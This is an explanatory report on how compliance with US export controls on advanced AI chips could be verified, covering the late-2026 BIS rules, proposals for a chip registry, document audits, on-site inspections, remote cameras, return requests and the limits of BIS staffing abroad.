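# Chip inspection and usage reconciliation as proof of compliance with AI chip export controls

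## What the export controls require and what a verifier must show

The United States restricts where its most capable AI chips may go and who may buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions, mainly by granting or refusing licences before sellers ship the chips. Once a chip is abroad, BIS has no routine way to show that it is still where the licence allowed it to go. Chip inspection and usage reconciliation is a method for showing this, similar to how nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A regulator would record where each chip should be, inspect a sample, and compare the results with what owners declare about which chips they hold and what work those chips do.

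Interest in such methods has grown with the evidence of smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (the industry often counts chips by the electricity they draw). Compliance has also become harder to verify. Until November 2026, the rules dealt almost entirely with shipping, buying and owning chips. Now they also cover customers who rent a chip's computing power over a network.

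### Chips, servers and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built to carry out many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual point of comparison, and analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers, metal cases that also hold ordinary processors, memory, network connections and cooling. Servers commonly hold eight AI chips, though some newer designs link 72 in a single rack. A data centre is the building that houses the racks and supplies them with power, cooling and network lines. A controlled chip is an AI chip, or a server containing one, that needs a US licence or a licence exception for some destinations or users.

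BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip operates on. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H200 has the same processor and TPP, but more and faster memory. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

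One such chip is of little use to anyone trying to build a leading model, because training spreads a single very large calculation over many chips that continually exchange intermediate results. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is about eight weeks of work for the cluster and would have taken a single chip more than 300 years. A verifier can therefore tolerate some uncertainty about individual chips, which break or get lost for ordinary reasons, as long as the method reliably catches the loss of hundreds or thousands. Such a loss is harder to detect when it is spread across many sites, for example as twenty chips from each of fifty sites.

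### From the chip designer to the end customer

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. TSMC or a packaging company joins the processor to its memory. Server builders such as Dell and Super Micro then buy the chips, usually already mounted on boards, and assemble complete machines. The largest cloud companies order directly from the builders, while smaller customers more often buy from a reseller, who has bought from a distributor. The end customer may run its own data centre or rent floor space in someone else's, and may rent out the computing power to clients, who may rent it out in turn.

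The chip designer generally knows which server builder received which chips, and the builder knows which serial numbers went into which server and where it shipped the server. After the first resale, the exporter has no such direct knowledge and depends on purchase orders, delivery papers and the buyer's statement about who the end user will be, all of which a dishonest reseller can supply. When the end customer rents out capacity, the exporter may not know who pays for it or who runs the work. The data centre operator knows who pays, but that is not always who runs the work.

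US export rules continue to apply to a chip after it leaves the exporter's control. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country to a new user or a new use. They also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can be subject to them without entering the United States. Liability often depends on "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites recent enforcement actions as evidence that a buyer's signed assurance does not protect a seller who has seen warning signs. Sellers therefore have their own reason to want stronger evidence than a signed assurance.

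### The rules in December 2026

The basic rule requires a licence to send controlled chips to countries that the United States has listed for reasons of national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. The arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5, has more than 20 members (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), including China, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the rules name Macau separately but treat it much the same way.

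A seller needs a licence to supply controlled chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are going to Singapore or Frankfurt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance on 31 May, when it was not enforcing some of its other licence requirements for the same chips.

Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would refuse licenses to sell advanced chips to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since 15 January 2026, relaxed that policy for a narrow class of chips. Officials now decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200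 does not.

The exporter has to certify a long list of conditions in its application. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, with enough supply that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Military, intelligence and weapons uses are prohibited. The buyer must keep the chips physically secure and screen its own customers so that no barred party gains remote access. The applicant must also list any remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, the eight countries named by the Bureau of Industry and Security: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. An independent laboratory on US soil must test each shipment before it leaves. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory may choose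 a representative sample from a batch instead of testing every chip.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. Sales records are enough to verify the 50% cap, and bench tests are enough to verify that a chip performs as the application describes. Both checks can be done in the United States. The promises about physical security and remote users are harder to verify because they concern what will happen in a Chinese data centre after delivery. The exporter makes these promises in advance, largely on the buyer's word, and the laboratory's certificate can't confirm them because it only covers the chip as it was on the day it left.

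The January policy is also limited to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, as Morgan Lewis explain. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license to send the same chips to China from a third country, or to sell them to a customer such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. An inspector who found a genuine H200 in Shanghai would therefore have to check its route and paperwork to establish whether it was there lawfully.

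The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the larger change. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and it has been in force since 19 November 2026.

BIS concluded in an advisory opinion in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one elsewhere. The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that the new rule materially narrows this position without overturning it. The control still applies to the hardware, but anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant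 volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Older accounts commonly state that the controls do not cover cloud computing, which was correct before this rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At the chips' ratings, that is about 760 H100s or H200s (fewer than a hundred eight-chip servers) or about 330 B200s. The total also includes chips across "linked data centres", so operators cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A verifier might therefore have to establish how an operator has networked its sites as well as what hardware each one contains.

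Two further provisions affect verification. First, an operator that bought chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. The duty therefore now covers people who use the chips after the exporter can no longer track them. Second, commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show to users of online shops and social media, are exempt. Two halls of identical servers rented to the same Chinese company can therefore differ in legal status because they run different programs.

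Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Their legal obligations before November are in dispute. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

The rule also adds a licence requirement for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or owner that its export authorisation does not allow. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt on condition of regular reporting, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the interval as monthly. Those reports could be useful to an inspector, who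 needs a declaration to check against. Governments that tolerate evasion could face penalties under the rule, including import restrictions and new licence requirements, which may make some of them more willing to let inspectors in.

The text could still change, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS now has to enforce.

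### Place, holder and use

A verifier working under these rules may have to show that a chip is in a permitted place, that a permitted party holds it, and that it is put to a permitted use. Evidence for one of these claims can do very little to support another. For example, TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies. US officials also suspect it of passing on chips. A count of the servers could reveal that chips had left for China, but not that Chinese clients were using chips still in their racks. BIS agents and local police made an on-site check in Singapore in June 2025, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports, and the Justice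 Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

Location is the easiest of the three to check. An inspector can go to the building, find the server and read the identifiers on the hardware. Timed signals from the chip may narrow down its position without a visit. Shipping papers are much weaker evidence, because they record only a declared destination and the goods can later be moved elsewhere.

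A verifier establishes who holds a chip mostly from sales contracts, leases, invoices, and company registers that trace ownership up to the ultimate parent. A site visit helps a little, because it can show who controls access to the building and who employs the technicians. But server labels don't identify the owner's parent company, and under the headquarters rule, where that parent is headquartered can decide whether the sale needed a licence.

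Of the things a verifier must show, how the chips are used is the least visible to an inspector. Suppose an operator in Malaysia lawfully holds 1,000 H200s, and inspectors find every one. If a Chinese company rents 700 of them, the total is about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the remote-access threshold. If it rents 800, the total is about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence unless the work falls under the recommender exemption. The hall looks the same in both cases. Without the licence, the 800-chip rental would be unauthorised remote use, in which an excluded party uses a controlled chip over a network while the chip stays where it is. To tell the two cases apart, a verifier needs customer identities, billing records, and logs of which machines served whom, perhaps with power readings as a cross-check. The operator produces nearly all of this evidence, so it is easier to falsify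 than evidence of where the chips are, and it must be checked against something the operator does not control.

Inspectors compare the book inventory, the number of chips an owner should hold according to the records, with the physical inventory, the number they can find and identify. The difference is the number of chips unaccounted for. If the records list 1,000 chips and inspectors identify 968, there are 32 to explain. The owner might produce papers showing that 24 went back to the manufacturer for repair and that a recycler destroyed six. If the manufacturer and the recycler confirm this, two remain unexplained. In usage reconciliation, the owner declares what work the chips did and for whom, and the verifier checks whether that fits the number of chips, the electricity they drew and the bills the customers paid.

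## The record of where each chip should be

Any such comparison starts from the book inventory, the record of where each chip should be, and BIS does not have one for most controlled chips abroad. An inspector who counts 968 genuine H200s in a Malaysian data centre knows only that 968 chips are there. The owner may have bought 968, 1,000 or 3,000, and may have borrowed some of the chips from a neighbouring company for the day. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are at a site only if they know which chips those are.

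A visit can still produce evidence when the records are vague. If BIS has a rough idea that a site should hold a very large number of chips, and the building could not house that many, Avellar and Grunewald think a violation is likely enough to justify an investigation. The building's power supply roughly limits how many chips it can run. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 chips need 1,250 servers and more than 12 megawatts, before cooling. A building with a one-megawatt supply could run about 100 of those servers, or 800 chips. If the owner said the rest were in storage, the inspector could ask to see them. But this method only catches large shortfalls. In a hall with space and power for 10,000 chips, an inspector without a list would probably not notice that 500 were missing.

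### What BIS already receives

A licence application gives BIS the type and quantity of chips, the companies involved, the end user and the intended use. It records what the exporter wanted to ship, which may be more than it did ship. It also exists only where the exporter needed a licence. Until 19 November 2026, BIS did not in practice require a licence to sell controlled chips to locally owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Most chips that reached these countries before then will have no application on record.

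Customs data fill part of this gap. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details, called Electronic Export Information, through the Automated Export System, a government database. The system issues a transaction number as proof that it has accepted the filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can consult these filings, but the public can't. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS would have to set up a secure way of sharing the filings if it wanted private auditors to use them.

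The filings cover only goods leaving the United States. A server assembled in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia does not appear in them, even though US export rules apply to it. If the sale took place in 2025, BIS may have neither a licence application nor a customs filing for it.

Exporters also collect end-user statements, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. The buyer signs before delivery, so the statement is only a promise.

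Exporters of some other goods already report serial numbers. As of December 2025, BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification* required anyone who shipped certain high-performance computers to a listed group of countries to report to BIS by the end of the following month, giving the end user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number and the serial numbers. But the exporter filed the report only once, and nobody had to correct it if the buyer sold the machine a year later.

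Since 2025, chip factories have had to tell BIS every quarter how many advanced chips of each type they sold to each designer, although they may leave out some designers that BIS has already approved. These figures could help estimate how many chips exist, but they don't show where the chips went after the designer took delivery.

Each of these records describes a single event, such as a request, a departure or a promise. Adding them up gives cumulative shipments, which can differ greatly from what a company holds today. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,600 chips from a US exporter in 2025. In early 2026 it resold 400 to a firm in Thailand, moved 150 to a second building, scrapped 16 failed chips and bought 200 from a local reseller. Assume every buyer was permitted. The company now has 1,384 chips, 1,234 of them in the original building, while the export filings still show 1,600. An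 inspector who had only the filings would find 366 chips missing from that building, although none had been diverted. A company that had sold 366 chips to a buyer in Shenzhen would leave the same gap and could offer the same explanation.

BIS may not find the answer in the company's own files either. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the general record-keeping rules for exports do not cover inventory logs.

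### The Validated End User programme

BIS did create one programme that required foreign data centres to report what they held. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up the Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU) authorisation, which allowed a data centre that passed BIS's vetting to receive controlled chips without a new licence for every shipment. In return, the data centre took on duties that ordinary buyers do not have. BIS said these could include on-site compliance reviews, extensive physical and digital security and new reporting requirements, and that the host government might also have to give assurances. The regulations would name each approved site and its location.

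Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that approved operators had to send BIS a record of their current inventory every six months, including when each item arrived and who received it. Companies that reexported chips to these sites had to file their own reports every six months, giving the recipient's name and address, any intermediaries, and the quantity and value of the goods. For those deliveries, BIS would have had reports from two different companies and could have checked them for discrepancies without sending anyone abroad.

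The operator still reported its own inventory, and a chip removed just after one report would not show up as missing until the next. The programme also covered only companies that had volunteered for scrutiny, and a smuggler has little reason to volunteer.

The inventory duty has probably ended. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the November rule on remote access removed the whole Data Center VEU framework. The programme's guidelines were still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, according to the copy in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, and Avellar and Grunewald described the duty as current in September.

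This is not certain. The November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for controlling chip exports worldwide that BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule had reworked Data Center VEU, but the programme was a few months older, so BIS could have removed the later changes and kept the original version. Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed "most" of the Diffusion Rule, which leaves open whether the original programme survives. If Gayed is right, the same rule that made BIS responsible for policing how data centres abroad use their chips also removed its clearest power to demand regular inventories from them.

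The monthly reports required under the exemption for US-headquartered companies are not an obvious replacement. Gayed dates the first reporting cycle to 1 December 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the reports. A seller may not hear of later movements. A large American cloud company that ships servers to its own data centre in Singapore is both the exporter and the holder, so its reports might come closer to an inventory, although BIS already trusted such companies enough to exempt them.

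### The registry proposal

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a more general solution in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wrote that a primary problem for enforcement was the lack of any reliable record of where chips should be, and recommended that BIS build a central registry of exported AI chips.

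Fist and Grunewald's registry would record an identifier and an owner for each chip. Manufacturers already give chips serial numbers that would serve as identifiers, and recent models also contain a unique cryptographic key for proving their identity. The exporter would supply the first entry. To let BIS legally require this, Fist and Grunewald suggested a licence with a "presumption of approval", which BIS would normally grant but which would oblige the exporter to report. They modelled this requirement on the serial-number reports for high-performance computers.

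Unlike with those reports, owners would have to keep the registry up to date by telling BIS whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. In the Malaysian example, the company would have reported the 400 chips it sold to Thailand and the 16 it scrapped, and whoever sold it the other 200 would have reported that sale. If the registry also listed locations, the company would have had to report the 150 it moved. An inspector would then arrive with a list of 1,234 serial numbers for the original building.

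A chip's owner may not be the company that houses it. The CNAS proposal makes the owner responsible for arranging an inspection with whoever has physical access. It also allows BIS to exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as these remain a small part of the market. An ordinary server holds eight chips, so a smuggler could try to exploit this exemption by buying single servers through many small companies.

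Building the registry would be cheap by the standards of export enforcement. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million, mostly for the registry, with BIS using its existing capacity for the inspections. They also estimated that about one million controlled chips were then in use outside the United States. A complete registry would let BIS draw a random sample of chips to inspect, which it cannot do from shipping records.

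BIS has not adopted the proposal. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described a central registry as something BIS could create. Congress has given more attention to location technology. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A registry would still be needed, because a signal placing a chip in Kuala Lumpur is evidence of compliance only if the regulator knows the chip should be there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering chips at specific places to guard against owners who fake a chip's location.

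### Following one server through its documents

Until there is a registry, an auditor has to reconstruct the record from commercial paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald propose doing this for a random sample of chips. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities use a similar method to check that every company in a supply chain has met their standards.

Suppose a builder in California sells an eight-chip H200 server to a cloud company in Malaysia, and an auditor picks that server from the builder's sales records. The auditor begins with the builder's commercial invoice, which is evidence that the builder billed this buyer for this model. The auditor compares the names, quantity and destination on it with those on the licence, the purchase order and the end-user statement. A dishonest builder could make up the invoice, and even a genuine invoice may name a shell company that a dishonest buyer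 has set up.

The next document is the customs filing. Its transaction number proves that someone declared the export to the US government, but not that the server left, because the filing comes before departure. The builder or its freight forwarder supplies the information in the filing, so if the invoice agrees with it, one person may just have copied the same details into both.

The air waybill and the carrier's tracking data are better evidence, because the airline usually has no stake in where the server ends up. They confirm that a crate travelled from California to Kuala Lumpur on a certain date, and faking that would normally take help from inside the carrier or the freight company. But the waybill lists only what the shipper declared, and the airline does not open the crate to check. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so the recorded weight might reveal that a crate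 was empty, but not that it held scrap metal of a similar weight.

Someone at the warehouse in Malaysia signs a receipt for the goods. If an independent logistics company runs the warehouse, the receipt is useful evidence that the crate arrived and that the item count matched the shipping papers. If the buyer runs it, the buyer could have written the receipt without receiving anything. Even an honest receipt is evidence only for the day of arrival, because the server could be moved the next morning.

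The last document is the rack list, the data centre's own record of which machine is in which position. It is the only one of these documents that covers where the server is now. It is also the easiest to falsify, because the operator can leave the server's entry in the spreadsheet after the server has gone.

If the builder is honest and the buyer is not, the invoice, customs filing and waybill can be accurate while the receipt and rack list are false. The auditor can follow the server with some confidence as far as the airport in Kuala Lumpur, but then has to rely on the buyer, which is the company under suspicion. Avellar and Grunewald rate documentation checks as low in effectiveness for this reason, and expect them to work mainly against people of low to moderate sophistication. They think the checks are useful in practice for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries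 are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

Reviewing these documents still seems worthwhile, since it is cheap and does not require a visit. BIS already has the authority to do it, though Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically BIS does so. They think language models could do much of the reading. The review can also produce a list of serial numbers for a later inspection.

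### Chips, servers and repairs

Whoever keeps the record has to decide what counts as one item. A thousand chips might be 125 eight-chip servers or about 14 racks of 72. Recording whole servers or racks means fewer entries and quicker inspections, because the inspector can read a label on the outside. But if the record lists only servers, an owner could remove and sell one chip from each, and the inspector would still find every server. Listing only chips would avoid this problem but make inspection harder, because the chips sit inside closed machines. A sensible compromise is to list both, with each chip's identifier under the server that contains it. Inspectors could then count the servers and check the contents of a few.

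Repairs complicate this record. When a technician replaces a failed chip, the server keeps its serial number but one of its eight chip identifiers changes. If the operator moves the chips into a new case, the serial number changes but the chip identifiers stay the same. A manufacturer may also return a different chip from the one it received for repair. Unless someone reports each change, honest owners will gradually accumulate discrepancies that look like diversion.

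The work this would create depends on how often chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which found that about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. The CNAS paper had estimated about 5%, based on the A100's specifications and experience with an older supercomputer. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 45 changes to report each year at the lower rate and 500 at the higher one. A company that already tracks its repairs could manage either number.

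The greater risk is that an owner will report a working chip as broken and sell it. A registry could guard against this by keeping the old chip listed under the owner's name until the manufacturer or recycler confirms receiving it. The confirmation would need to include the chip's own identifier, because a label can be moved to another chip.

### Foreign resellers

A registry's completeness depends on reports from the companies that handle the chips, and many of those companies are abroad. A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed documentation check does not cover these indirect sales, because following every transaction through several countries would not be feasible.

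BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign resellers without another government's consent. Arresting someone is harder, because the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then an extradition. A routine audit that traces a chip through a reseller in Bangkok requires the reseller's records and perhaps a visit to its premises. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without a formal agreement between the two governments. They also worry that a registry, which should ideally include reexports from third countries, might not get the necessary cooperation everywhere.

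The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries helps a little, because it covers transfers within each country as well as imports. A Malaysian reseller should therefore have to apply to BIS before selling servers to another Malaysian firm. The application creates a record of a sale that BIS might not have known about previously, although a reseller that intends to break the law will not apply.

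If a sale went unreported, a registry would at least still list the chip's last known owner. If that owner could not produce the chip for inspection, BIS could, under the CNAS proposal, investigate the owner and the chip's previous owners. It could also issue a temporary denial order to stop the owner from buying more chips, which would put pressure on a company that wants to stay in business. If the last known owner was a shell company that has since closed, BIS would have to start with whoever sold it the chip.

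## How an inspection is carried out, and by whom

An inspector with a list of serial numbers can check it against the hardware at the data centre. BIS already conducts end-use checks on foreign buyers of many kinds of controlled goods. In these visits, a BIS or other US official confirms the buyer's identity, or confirms that exported goods are present and in proper use. A check after delivery is called a post-shipment verification. Avellar and Grunewald have worked out how BIS, or private auditors it accredits, could inspect a hall full of AI chips.

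### Inside the data centre

Suppose a Malaysian company says it keeps 1,000 H200s in one building, in 125 eight-chip servers. Before the visit, it sends the inspector the export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. The inspector uses these to work out what to look for and where. Because the company submits these records before it knows which servers the inspector will ask to see, it can't easily rewrite the inventory afterwards to fit what the inspector finds.

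The company also names the people who will accompany the inspector and sends their credentials in advance. On arrival, the inspector checks that the same people have turned up. The check matters because whoever guides the inspector round a large building has a lot of influence over what the inspector sees. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection.

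The inspector then counts the servers. If there are only 90, the company has a large shortfall to explain. Even if there are 125, some could be borrowed, or could be a cheaper model in a similar case. So the inspector also reads the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compares them with the inventory, the operator's equipment database and any records BIS has.

The sample is useful only if the operator can't predict it. An operator who knows a day ahead that the inspector will check servers 14, 60 and 103 only has to have those servers in place. The inspector can avoid this by drawing the numbers inside the building. It would also make sense to sample in both directions, as accountants usually do when they check a warehouse's stock. The inspector can detect missing chips by picking entries from the list and looking for them in the racks, and borrowed chips by picking chips from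 the racks and looking for them on the list.

Anyone can copy a serial number onto a new sticker, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to examine labels for tampering. They also want inspectors to check that the equipment works, since smugglers can fill racks with replica servers. They suggest attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, as a stronger but slower confirmation.

During the visit the inspector takes photographs tagged with the time and place, saves screenshots of the matching inventory records, and uploads everything to a BIS database. A supervisor who was not there can then review the inspector's conclusion. Someone might also notice, months later, that the same server appears in photographs from two different sites.

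The last step is a report that lists the serial numbers the inspector confirmed, any discrepancies, the company's explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for further investigation. BIS could consult the report when the company next applies to renew a licence.

Visits under this procedure can be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's record. A surprise visit gives a dishonest operator less time to borrow servers or set up replicas, but it works only if the company has already filed its documents, because asking for them would reveal the visit. BIS staff currently notify the foreign government, the company or both in advance of a check, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026).

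### Cameras, video walkthroughs and return requests

Visits take a lot of labour and travel, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for sites where another method has revealed a problem. They describe fixed cameras, video walkthroughs and requests to send in a particular chip as cheaper substitutes.

They rate a method's effectiveness as high if it is hard to evade for every kind of opponent they consider, from small traders with shell companies to well-funded buyers with links to a state. A medium rating means that a sophisticated opponent can evade it. The ratings are their judgements, not test results, and they assessed costs only in general terms.

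| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | Main weakness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Highest, with staff time and travel for every visit | Invasive | Staged equipment | High |
| Fixed cameras | Below that of a visit, once someone has installed them | Relatively invasive, during set-up only | Fake or staged video | Medium |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Below that of a visit, with no permanent equipment | Relatively invasive | Fake or staged video | Medium |
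| Return request | No travel for the inspector, but US offices need storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers and replicas | High |

Fixed cameras let the auditor view the data centre's racks remotely over an encrypted stream. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already watches stored material through cameras in tamper-indicating housings. UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. Those cameras ran permanently, which could be their main advantage for AI chips too, because they might record someone wheeling servers out in the weeks between inspections.

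A dishonest operator could replace a camera's footage with a recording or an AI-generated scene. To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald propose putting a cryptographic certificate in each camera's hardware, so the auditor can tell which device produced the footage, and placing every camera within view of another. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around stored items. The operator would then have to fool several independent systems at once.

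Suitable cameras may be hard to find. The IAEA's are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an Axis camera with the right kind of certificate, but couldn't confirm that it marks its footage with the time and place. Even a good camera shows only the outside of a closed server, so inspectors can't tell from the footage whether the server holds eight chips or none.

In a walkthrough, an employee films the outside of the building, then the server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers, while the auditor gives directions. The auditor may ask to see the inside of a particular server, or tell the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Requests like these are hard to satisfy with a prepared recording, but they offer less protection as software gets better at generating video in real time.

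The employee could also be filming in the wrong building, since data halls look much alike. Avellar and Grunewald want the video to carry signed location data, but they accept that someone could forge it. An auditor would do well to ask for unbroken footage from the street to the rack.

In a return request, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check its identifiers and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because owners already swap out chips that fail, and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock while the chip is away. But BIS would need a registry of serial numbers to draw from, and diplomatic posts would need secure storage and people who can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with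 a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for this method may be generous. The short deadline is supposed to confirm that the chip was already in the country. But a direct flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler who could still get hold of the chip might bring it back in a suitcase and ship it from a Malaysian address. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose tracking data show where the driver collected the parcel, but not where the chip was the day before. Returning chips in time becomes much harder if BIS asks for many at once, or if the smuggler has sold them to someone who is using them to train a model.

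Newer hardware is also awkward to send. Nvidia's GB200 joins two AI chips and an ordinary processor on one board, so the owner might have to remove and ship the whole board.

### What BIS can do with its own staff

All these methods require staff, and BIS has few abroad. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS records list 2,988 end-use checks for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, or about 1,500 a year. Draft congressional findings before the House Rules Committee (2026) list more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries for fiscal 2024. These totals cover every kind of controlled export. BIS probably makes very few routine checks on AI chips, according to Onni Aarne and Grunewald in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a working paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

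Export control officers, whom BIS stations abroad, make most of the visits. According to the same draft findings, there were only 11 in 2025. At 1,400 checks a year, that is about 127 per officer, or one every two working days, including travel and paperwork. Aarne and Grunewald report that one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes four of the five countries under November's new licence requirement.

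The number of staff abroad may have grown since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler (2026) put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25. He may have counted other staff as well as export control officers, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is new hiring.

BIS has also had trouble following up the checks it does make. It rates a check "favorable" if the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, such as diversion, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company would not cooperate or could not be found. After an "unfavorable" rating, staff are supposed to open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list. After an "unverified" rating, they are supposed to put the company on the same watch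 list, and BIS may also add it to the public Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus. Officers rated 38 of them unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the combined share, almost 20%, as evidence that its checks are effective. But most of these were cases where the officer could not complete the check. BIS also picked these targets because they looked risky, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common diversion is.

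The inspector general's staff then reviewed the files for 157 of the checks. In 111 of them, shipping records or evidence from the visit were missing from BIS's case system. BIS staff produced additional documents for 79 of these on request, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping papers. Avellar and Grunewald's rule that inspectors upload their evidence after every visit would address much of these problems.

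BIS has not even completed all of its checks in China. Of 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it had left 99 open and had never carried out 23 of those, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS managers learned this from the audit. Their case system can't flag overdue checks, so someone has to look for them record by record.

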